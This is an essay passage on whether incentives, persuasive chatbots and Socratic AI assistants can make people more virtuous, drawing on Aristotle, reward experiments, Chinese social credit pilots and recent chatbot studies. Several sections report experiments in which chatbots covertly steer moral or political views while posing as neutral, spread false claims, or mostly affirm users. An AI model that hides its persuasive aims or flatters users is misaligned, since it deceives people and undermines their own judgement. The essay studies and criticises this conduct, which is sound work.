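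The 2011 paper includes one sign of crowding out. People who received a reward by surprise were less likely to donate later than people who received nothing. Since they had already decided to give, the reward could not have been their reason, but it may have changed how they thought of the donation afterwards. *Rewarding Volunteers* (2014), the published version of the trial, reports that the incentives had no long-term effects, so it would be unwise to rely much on this result. The 2014 finding counts against both the claim that the gift cards did lasting damage and the claim that they created a habit of giving.

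Two other studies are more encouraging. In *Blood Donations and Incentives*, lottery tickets increased donations, particularly among less motivated donors, and donations did not drop below their earlier level after the tickets stopped. A free cholesterol test made no discernible difference. In *Time for Blood*, Lacetera and Macis (2012) studied a law that gives blood donors paid leave from work. Donors who lost eligibility for the leave still gave more often than they had before they were eligible.

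That last finding is the best evidence here that a reward for helping others can lead to a lasting practice. But it only shows how often people donate, and a donor might keep going out of concern for patients, out of pride, or because the clinic keeps calling. To learn about character, researchers would have to look at what else the donors do, since a generous person also notices needs that no clinic has advertised. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities*, a review of the research, warns that incentives for one kind of good deed can draw people away from others. If Owen gave up his Thursday drives to earn gift cards for donating blood, the blood service would record an improvement but not the help he had stopped giving.

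According to the same review, early studies often found crowding out, but later work has been more mixed. That seems fair. Rewards can replace the motive that virtue requires, mostly in people who already have it, but little evidence suggests they usually do. A reward can get people who lack the motive started, but in most of these trials the effect after the reward ended was small or brief.

### Points for good citizenship in Rongcheng

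In late 2013, Rongcheng, a city on China's east coast, set up a points scheme to reward good conduct in general. It was one of several dozen local pilots of what the Chinese government calls social credit. China has never had a single national score for every citizen, as Brussee explains in *China's social credit score*.

*Life Inside China's Social Credit Laboratory* (Mistreanu, 2018) describes how the scheme worked. Each of the 740,000 adult residents started with 1,000 points. Residents lost five points for a traffic ticket and gained thirty for a city award, given for heroism or for looking after one's family in hard circumstances. They could also earn points by volunteering or giving to charity. Their points determined their grade, from A+++ down to D. High scorers could rent public bicycles without a deposit, got $50 off their winter heating and borrowed on better terms. About 90 per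 cent of residents had an A.

Much of the scheme was not very high-tech. For *The complex reality of China's social credit system*, Gan followed a woman who walked round a village near the city with pen and paper, recording good deeds. A man who spent eight hours putting up a basketball hoop got two points. Another got thirty for donating a television worth 3,000 yuan ($445), and two women got ten each because they had a son in the army in Tibet. High scorers received more rice, cooking oil and cash. Few people on the streets of the city had heard of the scheme, according to the South China Morning Post.

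Aristotle held that generosity depends on the giver's means rather than the size of the gift, but a village committee can check the price of a television more easily than it can judge how great a sacrifice the owner made by giving it away. The women with sons in Tibet got points for something their sons had done.

One detail in Mistreanu's report supports the scheme's defenders. Cars in Rongcheng stopped for pedestrians at crossings, which she had never seen in another Chinese city. A 32-year-old entrepreneur told her that drivers had at first worried about losing points, but "now we got used to it". Aristotle expected good laws to form habits in this way. But drivers can get used to stopping without caring about pedestrians, and they could still lose points when the entrepreneur spoke to her. Mistreanu also found that nobody there wanted to discuss difficult times with foreign journalists.

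In 2021 Rongcheng made the scheme voluntary and stopped deducting points. Brussee says that few people use the surviving local schemes and compares them to airline loyalty programmes. It would be useful to know whether drivers still stop when no points are at stake, though the police could still penalise them for not stopping.

A scoring system can also treat very different acts as equivalent. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System* summarises research by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas on a city they call "Meritown", whose rules in 2019 listed 124 kinds of good behaviour and 265 kinds of bad behaviour. Residents gained fifty points for three hundred hours of volunteering and lost fifty for abusing a family member, so someone who did both would end up with the same score as before. Public servants had to earn points every year to remain eligible for promotion,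 and from 2020 they could earn them only by volunteering, which made volunteering a condition of eligibility.

Scores also depend on opportunity. Rural residents of Meritown got 6 per cent of the opportunities for reward, while urban residents got 48 per cent. *Moral Digital Governance on the Ground*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, similarly found unequal access and uneven participation in more than two million records from a city's scheme in northern China. A villager with a low score may be as kind as anyone in town but have fewer chances to do good where an official will record it.

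### Praise, points and streaks from an AI system

No AI system gave the rewards in the experiments on fines, exercise and blood donation, so the results only suggest what might happen if one did. Suppose the council replaces Owen's five pounds with an app that praises him, awards points and keeps count of his drives.

Praise looks like the safest of these, because positive feedback increased motivation in Deci, Koestner and Ryan's analysis. It can also help Owen see what his neighbour needs next time, for example if the assistant remarks that waiting with her for the test results mattered more than giving her a lift. But Aristotle says in Book I that people want honour from those who have practical wisdom and who know them, to assure themselves that they are good. An assistant that congratulates everybody can't give Owen that assurance. The praise may stop motivating him if he notices that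 everybody gets it, and otherwise he may come to think too well of himself.

The effect of points is harder to predict, because they could act as praise or as a very small payment. Gneezy and Rustichini report an experiment in which people got 60 shekels for attending and then answered fifty questions from an IQ test. Those promised an extra tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those promised nothing extra. But Acland and Levy found that even a dollar a visit increased gym attendance. An app whose points convert into pennies might make Owen feel underpaid for something he had been glad to do for free, or it might get him to drive more often.

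A streak counts how many times in a row someone has done something, and returns to zero when they miss one. It could help with the problem that Acland and Levy observed, by keeping a new habit going through a holiday. But it also penalises every exception. Suppose Owen has driven his neighbour for forty Thursdays running, and on the forty-first she feels too ill to go and wants to rearrange. A kind driver would ring the hospital for her. The streak gives Owen a reason to talk her into going, and that reason gets stronger every week, whatever she needs. Keeping the streak would give him practice in overlooking such exceptions, and practical wisdom consists largely of noticing them.

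An AI system could avoid some of this by offering rewards only to people who have not started yet, as the evidence on gyms and blood donation suggests. The app could offer Owen nothing, since he drove for two years before anyone paid him. It could give a newcomer points for the first two months, then gradually phase them out. This would probably protect Owen's motives better than paying everyone, though the protection might not last if he found out that the man across the road was getting points for the same drive.

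This matters to the neighbour too. *Social credit scores reduce interpersonal cooperation and trust* reports experiments on economic decisions in which the scores had that effect. One possible reason is that a good deed is weaker evidence of good will when the doer gets credit for it. While Owen drove for nothing, his neighbour could take the lift as a sign that he cared about her. Once she learns about the points, she has to wonder whether he does, even if his reasons haven't changed.

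## Chatbots that change moral judgements and raise donations

A reward gives people a reason to act well that is unrelated to the merits of the act, whereas persuasion is supposed to work through those merits. If a chatbot convinced Owen that his neighbour dreads waiting alone for her test results, and he started staying with her at the hospital, he would be doing it for the same reason a kind person would. Persuasion is harder to describe as imposing anything than any other way an AI system can steer people.

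Recent experiments leave little doubt that chatbots can change people's moral judgements and get them to give more to charity, but it is much less clear that the chatbots made anyone a better person.

### Two experiments on moral judgement

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (April 2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as never intentionally harming an innocent person, and the other argued for whatever produced the most well-being overall. First, 124 people judged twenty moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they each discussed every dilemma with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas a third time, without a chatbot.

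Someone might reject a harmful act because it breaks a rule or because it does no good, and counting how often people approve of such acts would not show which. Lyu and colleagues therefore used a method from the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski. In ten of the dilemmas the harm is useful, meaning it leads to a better result overall, and in the other ten it is useless. A person's outcome score is the share of useless harms they reject minus the share of useful harms they reject. Their rule score is the share of useful harms they reject divided by one minus the outcome score. Someone who rejects nine of the ten useless harms and four of the ten useful ones gets an outcome score of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and a rule score of 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

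Lyu and colleagues report these scores on a standardised scale, where one unit is about one standard deviation. The rule-based chatbot raised its users' average rule score from −0.23 to 0.60, and it was 0.37 two weeks later. The outcome-based chatbot raised its users' average outcome score from −0.24 to 0.60, and it was 0.44 two weeks later. So about 70 per cent of the first increase and 80 per cent of the second remained. In each group the other score didn't change significantly.

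This experiment had no group that judged the dilemmas three times without using a chatbot. But the two groups started with nearly the same scores and moved in different directions, which repetition can't explain. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included people who never used a chatbot and found similar differences.

The participants in the second experiment then considered eleven new policies, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination and the torture of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues estimated that higher rule scores made people less willing to vote for each of them. Higher outcome scores had no consistent effect. The researchers had expected this, because people who worry about breaking moral rules often feel safer leaving things as they are.

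The other April study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* by Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), was smaller. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people read eight short descriptions of bad conduct, such as a manager promoting his relative despite her poor performance, or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler. For each one, they rated how immoral the conduct was from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated it again. In four rounds the chatbot discussed the conduct and tried to change the rating, and in the other four it chatted about something neutral, such as whether cats are better than dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight again.

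The researchers told the persuasive chatbot to act as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" and never to reveal which way it was pushing. To make someone judge more strictly, it raised points such as foreseeable harm and the duties of a job. To make someone more lenient, it mentioned the pressure on the person being judged or the chance of putting things right.

Among the 26 people who had given at least one low rating and came back for the follow-up, the average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 when the chatbot argued for strictness, and it was 4.67 two weeks later. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average among all 47 people fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. Ratings of conduct that participants had not discussed stayed near 5.5 throughout.

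### Starting ratings and effect sizes

In the study by Teng and colleagues, the chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random.

This design is vulnerable to regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose Mei would rate the manager's favouritism 4 on most days, but gives it a 3 because she is in a forgiving mood. If someone asks her again later, she will probably say 4 whether or not she has talked to anyone. Since the chatbot pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, changes like this would look like its effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which chatbots also mostly argued against people's starting positions,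 and warns that before-and-after changes in this design are not clean estimates of persuasion.

The problem could remain even though the average in the neutral rounds was stable, because high and low first ratings would move in opposite directions and cancel out. Teng and colleagues therefore split the neutral rounds by whether the first rating was high or low, and compared each set with the persuasive rounds that started on the same side of 5. Immediately after the conversations, ratings had moved significantly more in the persuasive rounds, although the result for leniency was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.045). The chatbot therefore probably changed people's judgements on the day.

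Their answer is weaker for the two weeks that followed. High ratings from the neutral rounds fell significantly during that time, as regression to the mean predicts, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that persuasion lasted. But the neutral ratings were falling towards the lowered ones, so part of the drop in the persuasive rounds would have happened without any persuasion. They needed to compare the first and last ratings in matched persuasive and neutral rounds, but they don't report that comparison. Lyu and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the direction of persuasion at random.

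Teng and colleagues also say that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the numbers behind this claim appear to be mistaken. They report values of Cohen's *d* that would be enormous for a five-minute chat. Cohen's *d* is normally an average difference divided by a standard deviation, and 0.8 conventionally counts as large. For strictness they give 1.58 immediately and 2.27 two weeks later. For leniency, among the same 26 people, they give 0.74 and then 1.04.

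The reported effect sizes don't fit the study's own significance tests. If the average change among 26 people were 1.58 times the standard deviation of their changes, the *t* statistic would be about 8 and the *p* value less than one in a million, but Teng and colleagues report a *p* value of 0.001. The 1.58 looks like the standard deviation itself. Dividing the average change of 1.25 points by 1.58 gives an effect size of 0.79 and a *t* statistic of about 4, which matches the reported *p* value after correction for three comparisons. The other figures for these 26 people fit the same explanation.

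With this correction, the effect for strictness was 0.79 at first and 0.65 two weeks later, and the effect for leniency was 0.54 and then 0.51. Among all 47 people, the effect for leniency was 0.61 and then 0.64. These effects are still respectable, but they don't show persuasion getting stronger with time. Teng and colleagues also found no significant change when they compared the second and third ratings directly.

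### Hidden persuasion and real money

Teng and colleagues worry that chatbots could change people's values without anyone noticing. Because participants rated the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one about equally likeable and convincing, the researchers infer that they were unaware of the influence. That doesn't follow, since someone can notice that a chatbot is meant to change her mind and still find it no more convincing than the neutral one. It would have been better to ask participants directly whether they noticed the influence.

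*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 3,160 people were given a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. For others it behaved normally, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation. The hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

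The subject may not have come up often, whereas Teng and colleagues made people discuss each case for five minutes. Together, the two experiments suggest that persuasion depends more on having someone's attention than on secrecy. That is mildly reassuring for anyone who thinks of persuasive AI as a subtler version of the God Machine, because people can ignore a chatbot.

People can change their moral ratings and political views without spending any money. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether AI could also persuade people to give money. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children, and paid them £140 an hour. The canvassers competed against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation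 achieves. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. After a text conversation of about ten minutes, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than people who had chatted about a neutral subject. The canvassers raised giving by 6.6 pence. Most of the AI's advantage over the canvassers came from larger gifts rather than more donors. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and the average gift among donors was 12.9 pence higher.

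This is the only one of the four studies in which anyone did something for another person. Unlike Nadia, who never noticed her payroll donations, a donor who has just read what the money will do knows that she is giving, has decided to give, and may well be doing it for the children's sake. That one act could meet all of Aristotle's conditions except a settled character.

About four and a half months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the participants another pound and let them donate again. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second gift. That is disappointing for anyone who hoped persuasion would start a habit, but the test was not very sensitive. Even with the 33-point increase that Heger and Slonim found after a week, the AI's six extra donors in every hundred would have produced only about two extra donors the second time, which would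 be easy to miss.

### What two weeks of agreement can show

Lyu and colleagues argue that because the changes lasted two weeks, participants had internalised the chatbot's arguments instead of superficially complying with them. They cite a 1958 paper by the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who distinguished three ways of accepting influence. In compliance, people go along with someone to get a reward or avoid trouble. In identification, they adopt a view because of their relationship with whoever holds it. In internalisation, they adopt a view because it fits their own values.

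That the changes in judgement persisted is decent evidence that participants weren't just complying with the chatbot, because it was gone by the third round and nobody had anything to gain by agreeing with it. But a view that someone adopted because a clever adviser held it can also last for two weeks. Participants judged the same twenty dilemmas each time, so some may also have repeated answers they remembered. The policy ratings suggest that the rule-based chatbot changed more than the answers to those dilemmas, but participants gave these ratings straight after the conversations, so they don't show that the wider change lasted.

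Even if Mei did internalise a stricter view of favouritism, Aristotle would still ask how she acts. In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he distinguishes choice from opinion, and says that we have a certain character because we choose good or bad things, not because we hold certain opinions. If Mei later runs a department and her cousin applies for a promotion he doesn't deserve, she may disapprove of favouritism and promote him anyway. Aristotle calls people incontinent when they judge correctly but give in to a desire or feeling, and he does not count them as virtuous.

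Just after setting out the three conditions in Book II, Aristotle complains that most people "take refuge in theory" instead of doing virtuous acts, and expect philosophy to make them good. He compares them to patients who listen carefully to the doctor and then do nothing the doctor ordered. Someone who has discussed twenty dilemmas with a chatbot has likewise studied a lot of theory without practising virtuous acts.

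Participants in Teng and colleagues' experiment also rated how much punishment each person deserved, and the change in their moral judgements hardly carried over to these ratings. The persuasive chatbot had a small overall effect on the punishment ratings immediately and none that the researchers could detect two weeks later, although people it had made stricter did recommend more punishment at the follow-up. Someone can reasonably think an act is worse without wanting a harsher penalty, but if Mei's values had changed deeply, one would expect to see it in more than one kind of judgement.

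Two weeks is also far too short to establish a settled character. In Book VII Aristotle says that students who have just started a subject can string its phrases together without understanding them, because the subject "has to become part of themselves, and that takes time". Changes in opinion can also fade. In their experiments on political attitudes, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after a conversation with an AI and found that its effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9. Moral judgements may be more stable than opinions about policy, but nobody has followed the participants in either April study for that long.

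Another reason for doubt is that the chatbots could push people in either direction. In Teng and colleagues' study, the same people became stricter about some cases and more lenient about others, depending on a rule that had nothing to do with right and wrong. If a participant thought it very wrong for a teacher to hit a pupil, the chatbot looked for excuses for the teacher. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories with almost 4,000 Americans who weren't sure what to believe. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and participants rated the models as more informative when they argued for the conspiracy. If people adopt whichever view the speaker argues for, their new opinions reflect the speaker more than themselves.

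This argument is good but not decisive. There are things to say on both sides about a teacher with a ruler, and a juror who has heard only the prosecution will lean towards guilt without being a mere follower. Participants may have responded sensibly to what they heard, but not heard enough. But practical wisdom includes noticing what an adviser has left out, and there is little sign that participants did this. There is little sign of practical wisdom in the policy ratings either. A person who becomes warier of compulsory vaccination and torture at the same time may have acquired a general dislike of change rather than the ability to see what each case requires.

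### Persuasion as a way to choose well

It would be strange if being persuaded counted against a person's virtue, since most people owe some of their best decisions to someone who talked them into it. Aristotle quotes the poet Hesiod, who ranks the man who works everything out for himself first, but also calls the man who listens to good advice good, and has contempt only for the man who does neither. Aristotle also says that reason can persuade the part of the soul that has desires. His evidence is that people advise, reprove and encourage each other, which would be hard to explain if advice could never improve what people want.

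A defender of persuasive chatbots can add that people must hold a moral opinion before they can act on it. Until Mei believes that promoting her cousin would be unfair, she can't refuse to do it for that reason. A conversation can give her that belief, and she can then practise acting on it. Unlike Proast's magistrate, a chatbot can get people to consider reasons without penalising anyone.

There is also evidence that chatbots persuade people through the content of what they write. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment on why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. When the researchers told the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterarguments, belief fell much less than in ordinary persuasive conversations. When they let it give facts and counterarguments but removed the instruction to persuade, belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as in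 the ordinary conversations. If participants had been deferring to an impressive machine, the facts should have mattered less.

The findings of Hackenburg and colleagues make this less comforting. In their experiments on political attitudes, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the number of claims strongly predicted how far people's attitudes moved. But false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones, and people could hardly tell which conversation partners had been inaccurate. The researchers raise the possibility that people treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, in which case they are responding more to the amount of reasoning than to its content.

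That verdict is too harsh on everyone who believed something false. Nobody can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, and a false statistic can look like a good reason to an honest listener. She may reason well from bad information. The responsibility then lies with whoever built or instructed the chatbot. Developers can help reduce the problem. Costello and colleagues found that telling a model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies.

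The donation experiment is a fair test of how much persuasion can contribute to virtue. At its best, the AI told people something true about what a pound could do, and they donated more. Aristotle thought people must perform many such acts before they develop a virtuous character, and one good conversation leads to only one. The same is true of a good conversation with a friend, yet friends can still help each other become better.

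### When persuading becomes imposing

Persuasion usually works through a person's choice, so it doesn't count as imposing on its own. The political communication researcher Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation deceives them instead. This distinction is sensible, although many conversations involve some of both.

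Lying is the clearest case. Suppose a chatbot invents a figure and tells a donor that her pound will vaccinate ten children. She deliberates and decides to vaccinate ten children, but her pound goes to something else. Like the debtor who hands over an envelope without knowing what is in it, she did not choose what she actually did, even if the money does some good.

The chatbot's selection of reasons is harder to judge. A barrister mentions only what helps her client, but nobody thinks she imposes a verdict, because the jury knows whose side she is on and will hear from the other side. Teng and colleagues' chatbot was just as one-sided, but it had instructions to act as a neutral coach. Mei could inspect every reason it gave her but not how it had picked them, and she may have given them extra weight because she thought a neutral adviser had found nothing to say on the other side.

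One test is whether she would keep her new opinion after learning what the chatbot had been doing. If she would, the reasons persuaded her and the secrecy was unnecessary, though she might still resent it. If she would not, her opinion depended on her mistake about the speaker, and the chatbot had partly decided for her. Researchers could test this by telling participants about the instructions and then asking for their ratings again.

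In *Just the Facts*, telling people beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, and belief in the conspiracy still fell by 9.1 points. By contrast, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reports that a short general warning made people shift less in political conversations. Part of the usual effect may rely on people forgetting that someone is trying to influence them. But the warning may also make people dismiss good reasons along with bad ones, so a weaker effect after a warning doesn't prove that the chatbot was manipulating anyone.

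Even an honest and open persuader can leave people too little room to think. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI sent messages of nearly 300 words in under a second, while champion debaters took a minute and a half to write about 50. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it was only as persuasive as the debaters were after coaching. It still shifted political attitudes by roughly ten points, down from fourteen, so most of the effect did not depend on longer, faster messages. The other four points are hard to interpret, because people may have learned more from the longer messages or may just have had less chance to object to them.

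People may also object less because they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought of an AI's position as fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

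The chatbot didn't impose anything on the participants, because they were free to argue and chose not to. But arguing back is a large part of how people test a reason, and someone who skips it has deliberated less than she would have with a friend. A developer who wanted users to reach their own conclusions could have the chatbot ask for their objections before continuing. That chatbot would probably persuade fewer users and would start to resemble an assistant that avoids directing them at all.

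## Assistants that question users or serve goals the users set

Suppose Daniel's sixteen-year-old son, Leo, promised to be home by midnight and came in at two. Daniel shouted at him, and the next morning Daniel asks an AI assistant whether to ground Leo for a month. The assistant could tell Daniel what to do. It could ask him questions until he reaches an answer himself. Or it could remind him that in January he asked for help becoming a more patient father, and help him act on that goal.

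An assistant that questions Daniel leaves the judgement to him, and one that serves a goal he has set leaves the choice of aim to him. Both designs are meant to help people live better without imposing anything on them, but the assistant still decides a good deal in each.

### Verdicts and questions

Before chatbots could hold much of a conversation, philosophers proposed moral advisers that give verdicts. Lara describes two of these proposals. In Savulescu and Maslen's proposal, the user ranks values from a list, and the system recommends what to do based on that ranking. In Giubilini and Savulescu's, the user picks a version of the adviser that fits their outlook. The system then works out what an ideal observer with those values would decide. An ideal observer knows all the facts, has a good imagination, and is impartial, calm and consistent. Daniel might pick a version that gives a lot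 of weight to children's independence, and it might recommend that he ground Leo for a weekend.

Daniel supplies the values and can ignore the recommendation, and Lara accepts that this respects his autonomy better than a machine that decides for him or nudges him. But Daniel does nothing between choosing his values and accepting the recommendation. He needn't understand how his values lead to it, so his judgement is unlikely to improve, and without the adviser he would decide as he did before. He may also question his values less once a system he trusts has based its advice on them. Lara says that Savulescu and Maslen recognise that their adviser might encourage deference more than "deep reflection".

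Some evidence suggests that people defer to chatbots. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), advice from ChatGPT influenced people's judgements about a moral dilemma whether or not the advice came with an argument. The researchers conclude that the chatbot's skill at arguing doesn't explain its influence, and that people will take almost any advice that relieves them of the burden of a dilemma.

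*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in real conversations, some of them more than two hundred exchanges long. Users asked an AI whether their spending, dating or career choices were all right, and it told them what they "should" and "must" do. They often replied "you're right" or "I'll do it", and adopted its standards "without independent moral reasoning". These users look a lot like the man in Book VI who obeys a wise person instead of becoming wise, though the transcripts don't show whether they thought the advice over later.

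A verdict can also start someone thinking. If a friend told Daniel that a month was ridiculous, he might ask why, and learn something from the answer. Lara's criticism applies best to people who consult an adviser every time and never argue with it.

Lara's alternative is SocrAI, an assistant that questions users instead of giving verdicts. It develops an earlier proposal by Lara and Jan Deckers. The user offers a tentative answer, and the assistant tests it by asking about the facts, concepts and logic. It might ask whether Daniel knows why Leo was late, whether he is punishing the broken promise or the two hours he spent worrying, and whether he would have grounded Leo's sister for a month. It might also explain what the main ethical theories imply about punishment. Daniel then defends or revises his answer, and the questions continue. Lara expects that with enough of this training, he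 would learn to ask such questions without the assistant.

In Lara's design, the assistant also monitors users and their surroundings, so it could warn Daniel that he has slept for only four hours. It could use virtual reality to show him the evening from Leo's side. Lara wants the virtual reality to help users understand what other people think and feel, without pushing them to feel sorry for anyone. The assistant shouldn't look like a person or an animal, or imitate emotions, because users who became attached to it would be easier to manipulate.

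A researcher who has analysed the proposal said in Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People* that nobody had developed it commercially, although some companies had contacted Lara. In 2021 Lara worried that conversations with virtual assistants were slow and sometimes useless. That is no longer much of an obstacle, and Daniel can tell an ordinary chatbot to question him without giving its opinion.

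An assistant that trains people to argue without caring what they conclude might produce skilled sophists. Lara replies that many bad moral positions are inconsistent, conceptually confused or factually wrong, so they wouldn't survive the questioning. Many are, but a thoroughly selfish father can be consistent and well informed. Lara excludes him by also requiring users to justify their moral values from an impersonal point of view that gives everyone's interests equal consideration. This requirement is sensible but hardly neutral, because plenty of people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers. The assistant would be teaching a particular moral outlook, though a very general one. It needn't be imposing that outlook, provided Daniel can question the requirement too.

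### Koralus on questions and nudges

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues that assistants should question users, for reasons that have little to do with virtue. People who refuse AI's help may become unable to cope with the number of decisions they face, while those who accept it may end up living by somebody else's priorities, which Koralus calls "autocomplete for life". AI nudges make this second danger worse because they steer people toward ends a designer has chosen and could influence almost every decision.

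One of Koralus's objections to nudges is that they can stop people learning. When employers commonly provided a guaranteed pension, workers could do well by taking what they were given. After the pension system changed, the same habit served them badly. Automatic enrolment in an investment fund may correct the immediate problem, but it gives workers no more experience of financial planning, and the fund may not suit them after the next change. Koralus therefore thinks a default's effect on people's ability to adapt matters as much as whether it is a good choice today. Similarly, a system that helped Daniel through Leo's teenage years might leave him no wiser about how to respond when Leo is thirty and asks to move back home.

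Koralus concedes that people can't think about everything and need some defaults. Koralus uses philosophy teaching to explain how a system could still influence a person's views and leave them that person's own. Suppose some students think that knowledge is justified true belief. Their tutor asks about someone who looks at a stopped watch at noon, when it happens to show twelve o'clock. She has a true belief and a good reason for it, but most students decide that she doesn't know the time, and so give up their definition. They use their own judgment to change their view, even though the tutor prompted the change.

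Koralus calls the goal "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek for asking questions. A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would still hold it after considering an appropriate range of further questions. The range needn't include every question; someone at dinner with friends doesn't have to ask whether they might be having dinner with even better friends somewhere else. A good tutor makes sure the student has faced the main questions about a subject, and doesn't mind if the student's answers differ from the tutor's. Koralus wants AI to do the same for decisions of every kind.

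Questions can also manipulate people, as Koralus admits. A man in a hurry opens a food delivery app to order fish and vegetables, and the app asks whether he has seen what is most popular in his area today. He orders that instead for fear of missing out, though he wouldn't defend the choice if he stopped to think. Teng and colleagues instructed their persuasive chatbot to present ethical considerations "through questions and comparisons", but it was still secretly steering people.

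Koralus's remedy is an assistant that seeks the truth itself and chooses questions that help the user seek it too. An outsider can't easily check whether an assistant does this. Even an honest assistant's opinions affect which questions it asks, and the user would have trouble noticing the ones it left out. It would help if the assistant regularly asked the questions that most challenged whatever the user seemed about to conclude, even when it agreed with the user.

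If the assistant did all this well, Daniel's decision would be his own in a strong sense, but it might still be a bad one. He could consider every question and still conclude that fear is the best way to control a teenager. Aristotle's self-indulgent man likewise stands by his choices. Equilibrium is a good account of what makes a judgement someone's own, but virtue also requires the judgement to be good.

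### Patients who listen to the doctor

Aristotle complained that people who discuss virtue instead of practising it are like patients who listen to their doctor and then do nothing. His complaint applies especially to an assistant that questions its users. A persuasive chatbot at least urges people to do something, while SocrAI offers almost nothing except discussion. Daniel is in one way worse off than the patient, because the patient's doctor has prescribed a treatment.

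In Book I, chapter 3 of the Nicomachean Ethics, Aristotle says that young people can't benefit from studying ethics, because they follow their passions and "the end aimed at is not knowledge but action". He says the same of older people who are "youthful in character". But he thinks the knowledge greatly benefits people who already desire and act as reason directs. If Daniel can usually hold his tongue, working out when he should may help him. But if he shouts at Leo no matter what he decided the night before, more discussion will mostly help him describe what he did wrong more accurately.

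*The Socratic Dialogue as a Method for Virtue Ethics in AI* (Wilders, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and Dobbe, 2025) cites research which found that professional ethicists don't act more ethically than other people. This is discouraging for the idea that discussing ethics improves conduct, but it doesn't quite test what Lara has in mind, since an ethicist may spend years on the theory of punishment without discussing how she disciplines her own children.

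Discussing a decision does not necessarily affect it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. The average amounts did not differ significantly: £25.80 for people who first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, £28.30 for those who discussed it with another participant, and £30.40 for those who discussed it with nobody.

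But hardly anyone in this experiment faced Socratic questioning. The chatbot affirmed what users wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and both very rarely challenged users openly. When Maier and colleagues had the model make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all twenty times. When it suggested an amount to a user, the average was £36.70, apparently because it adjusted its advice to suit the person asking. The result gives good reason to doubt that agreeable conversation makes people generous, but much less reason to doubt that hard questions would.

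Lara acknowledges that the assistant would train judgement but not motivation, and replies that a convincing argument can arouse desires indirectly and that people care more about conclusions they have worked for. Lara offers this as a plausible assumption, and many teachers would agree. But it doesn't help Daniel much, because he probably knew on Saturday night that he shouldn't be shouting. Lara also expects the assistant to attract mainly people who already agree with Socrates that an unexamined life isn't worth living.

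A better reply is that discussion can be part of practice if it stays close to what the person is doing. Aristotle says in Book II that people must consider for themselves what suits each occasion, as doctors and navigators do. If Daniel talks on Sunday about what he said to Leo on Saturday, and has to face Leo again on Monday, he is more like a musician having a lesson between concerts than a patient ignoring the doctor. The assistant could help by asking him a week later what he did. Lara's earlier proposal with Deckers included recommendations for carrying out decisions, which would help here, though an assistant that recommends and follows up does more than ask questions.

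Wilders and colleagues studied a discussion of this practical sort, led by a person. Seven employees of a bank in the Netherlands, who worked with AI systems that look for fraud and terrorist financing, met for about two and a half hours. Four were data scientists, two were lawyers and one specialised in compliance and ethics. A professional facilitator helped them agree on a question, how far "we want a machine to track down crime", and then had them examine a real experience from their work. A note-taker kept minutes because the facilitator thought a recording would inhibit people.

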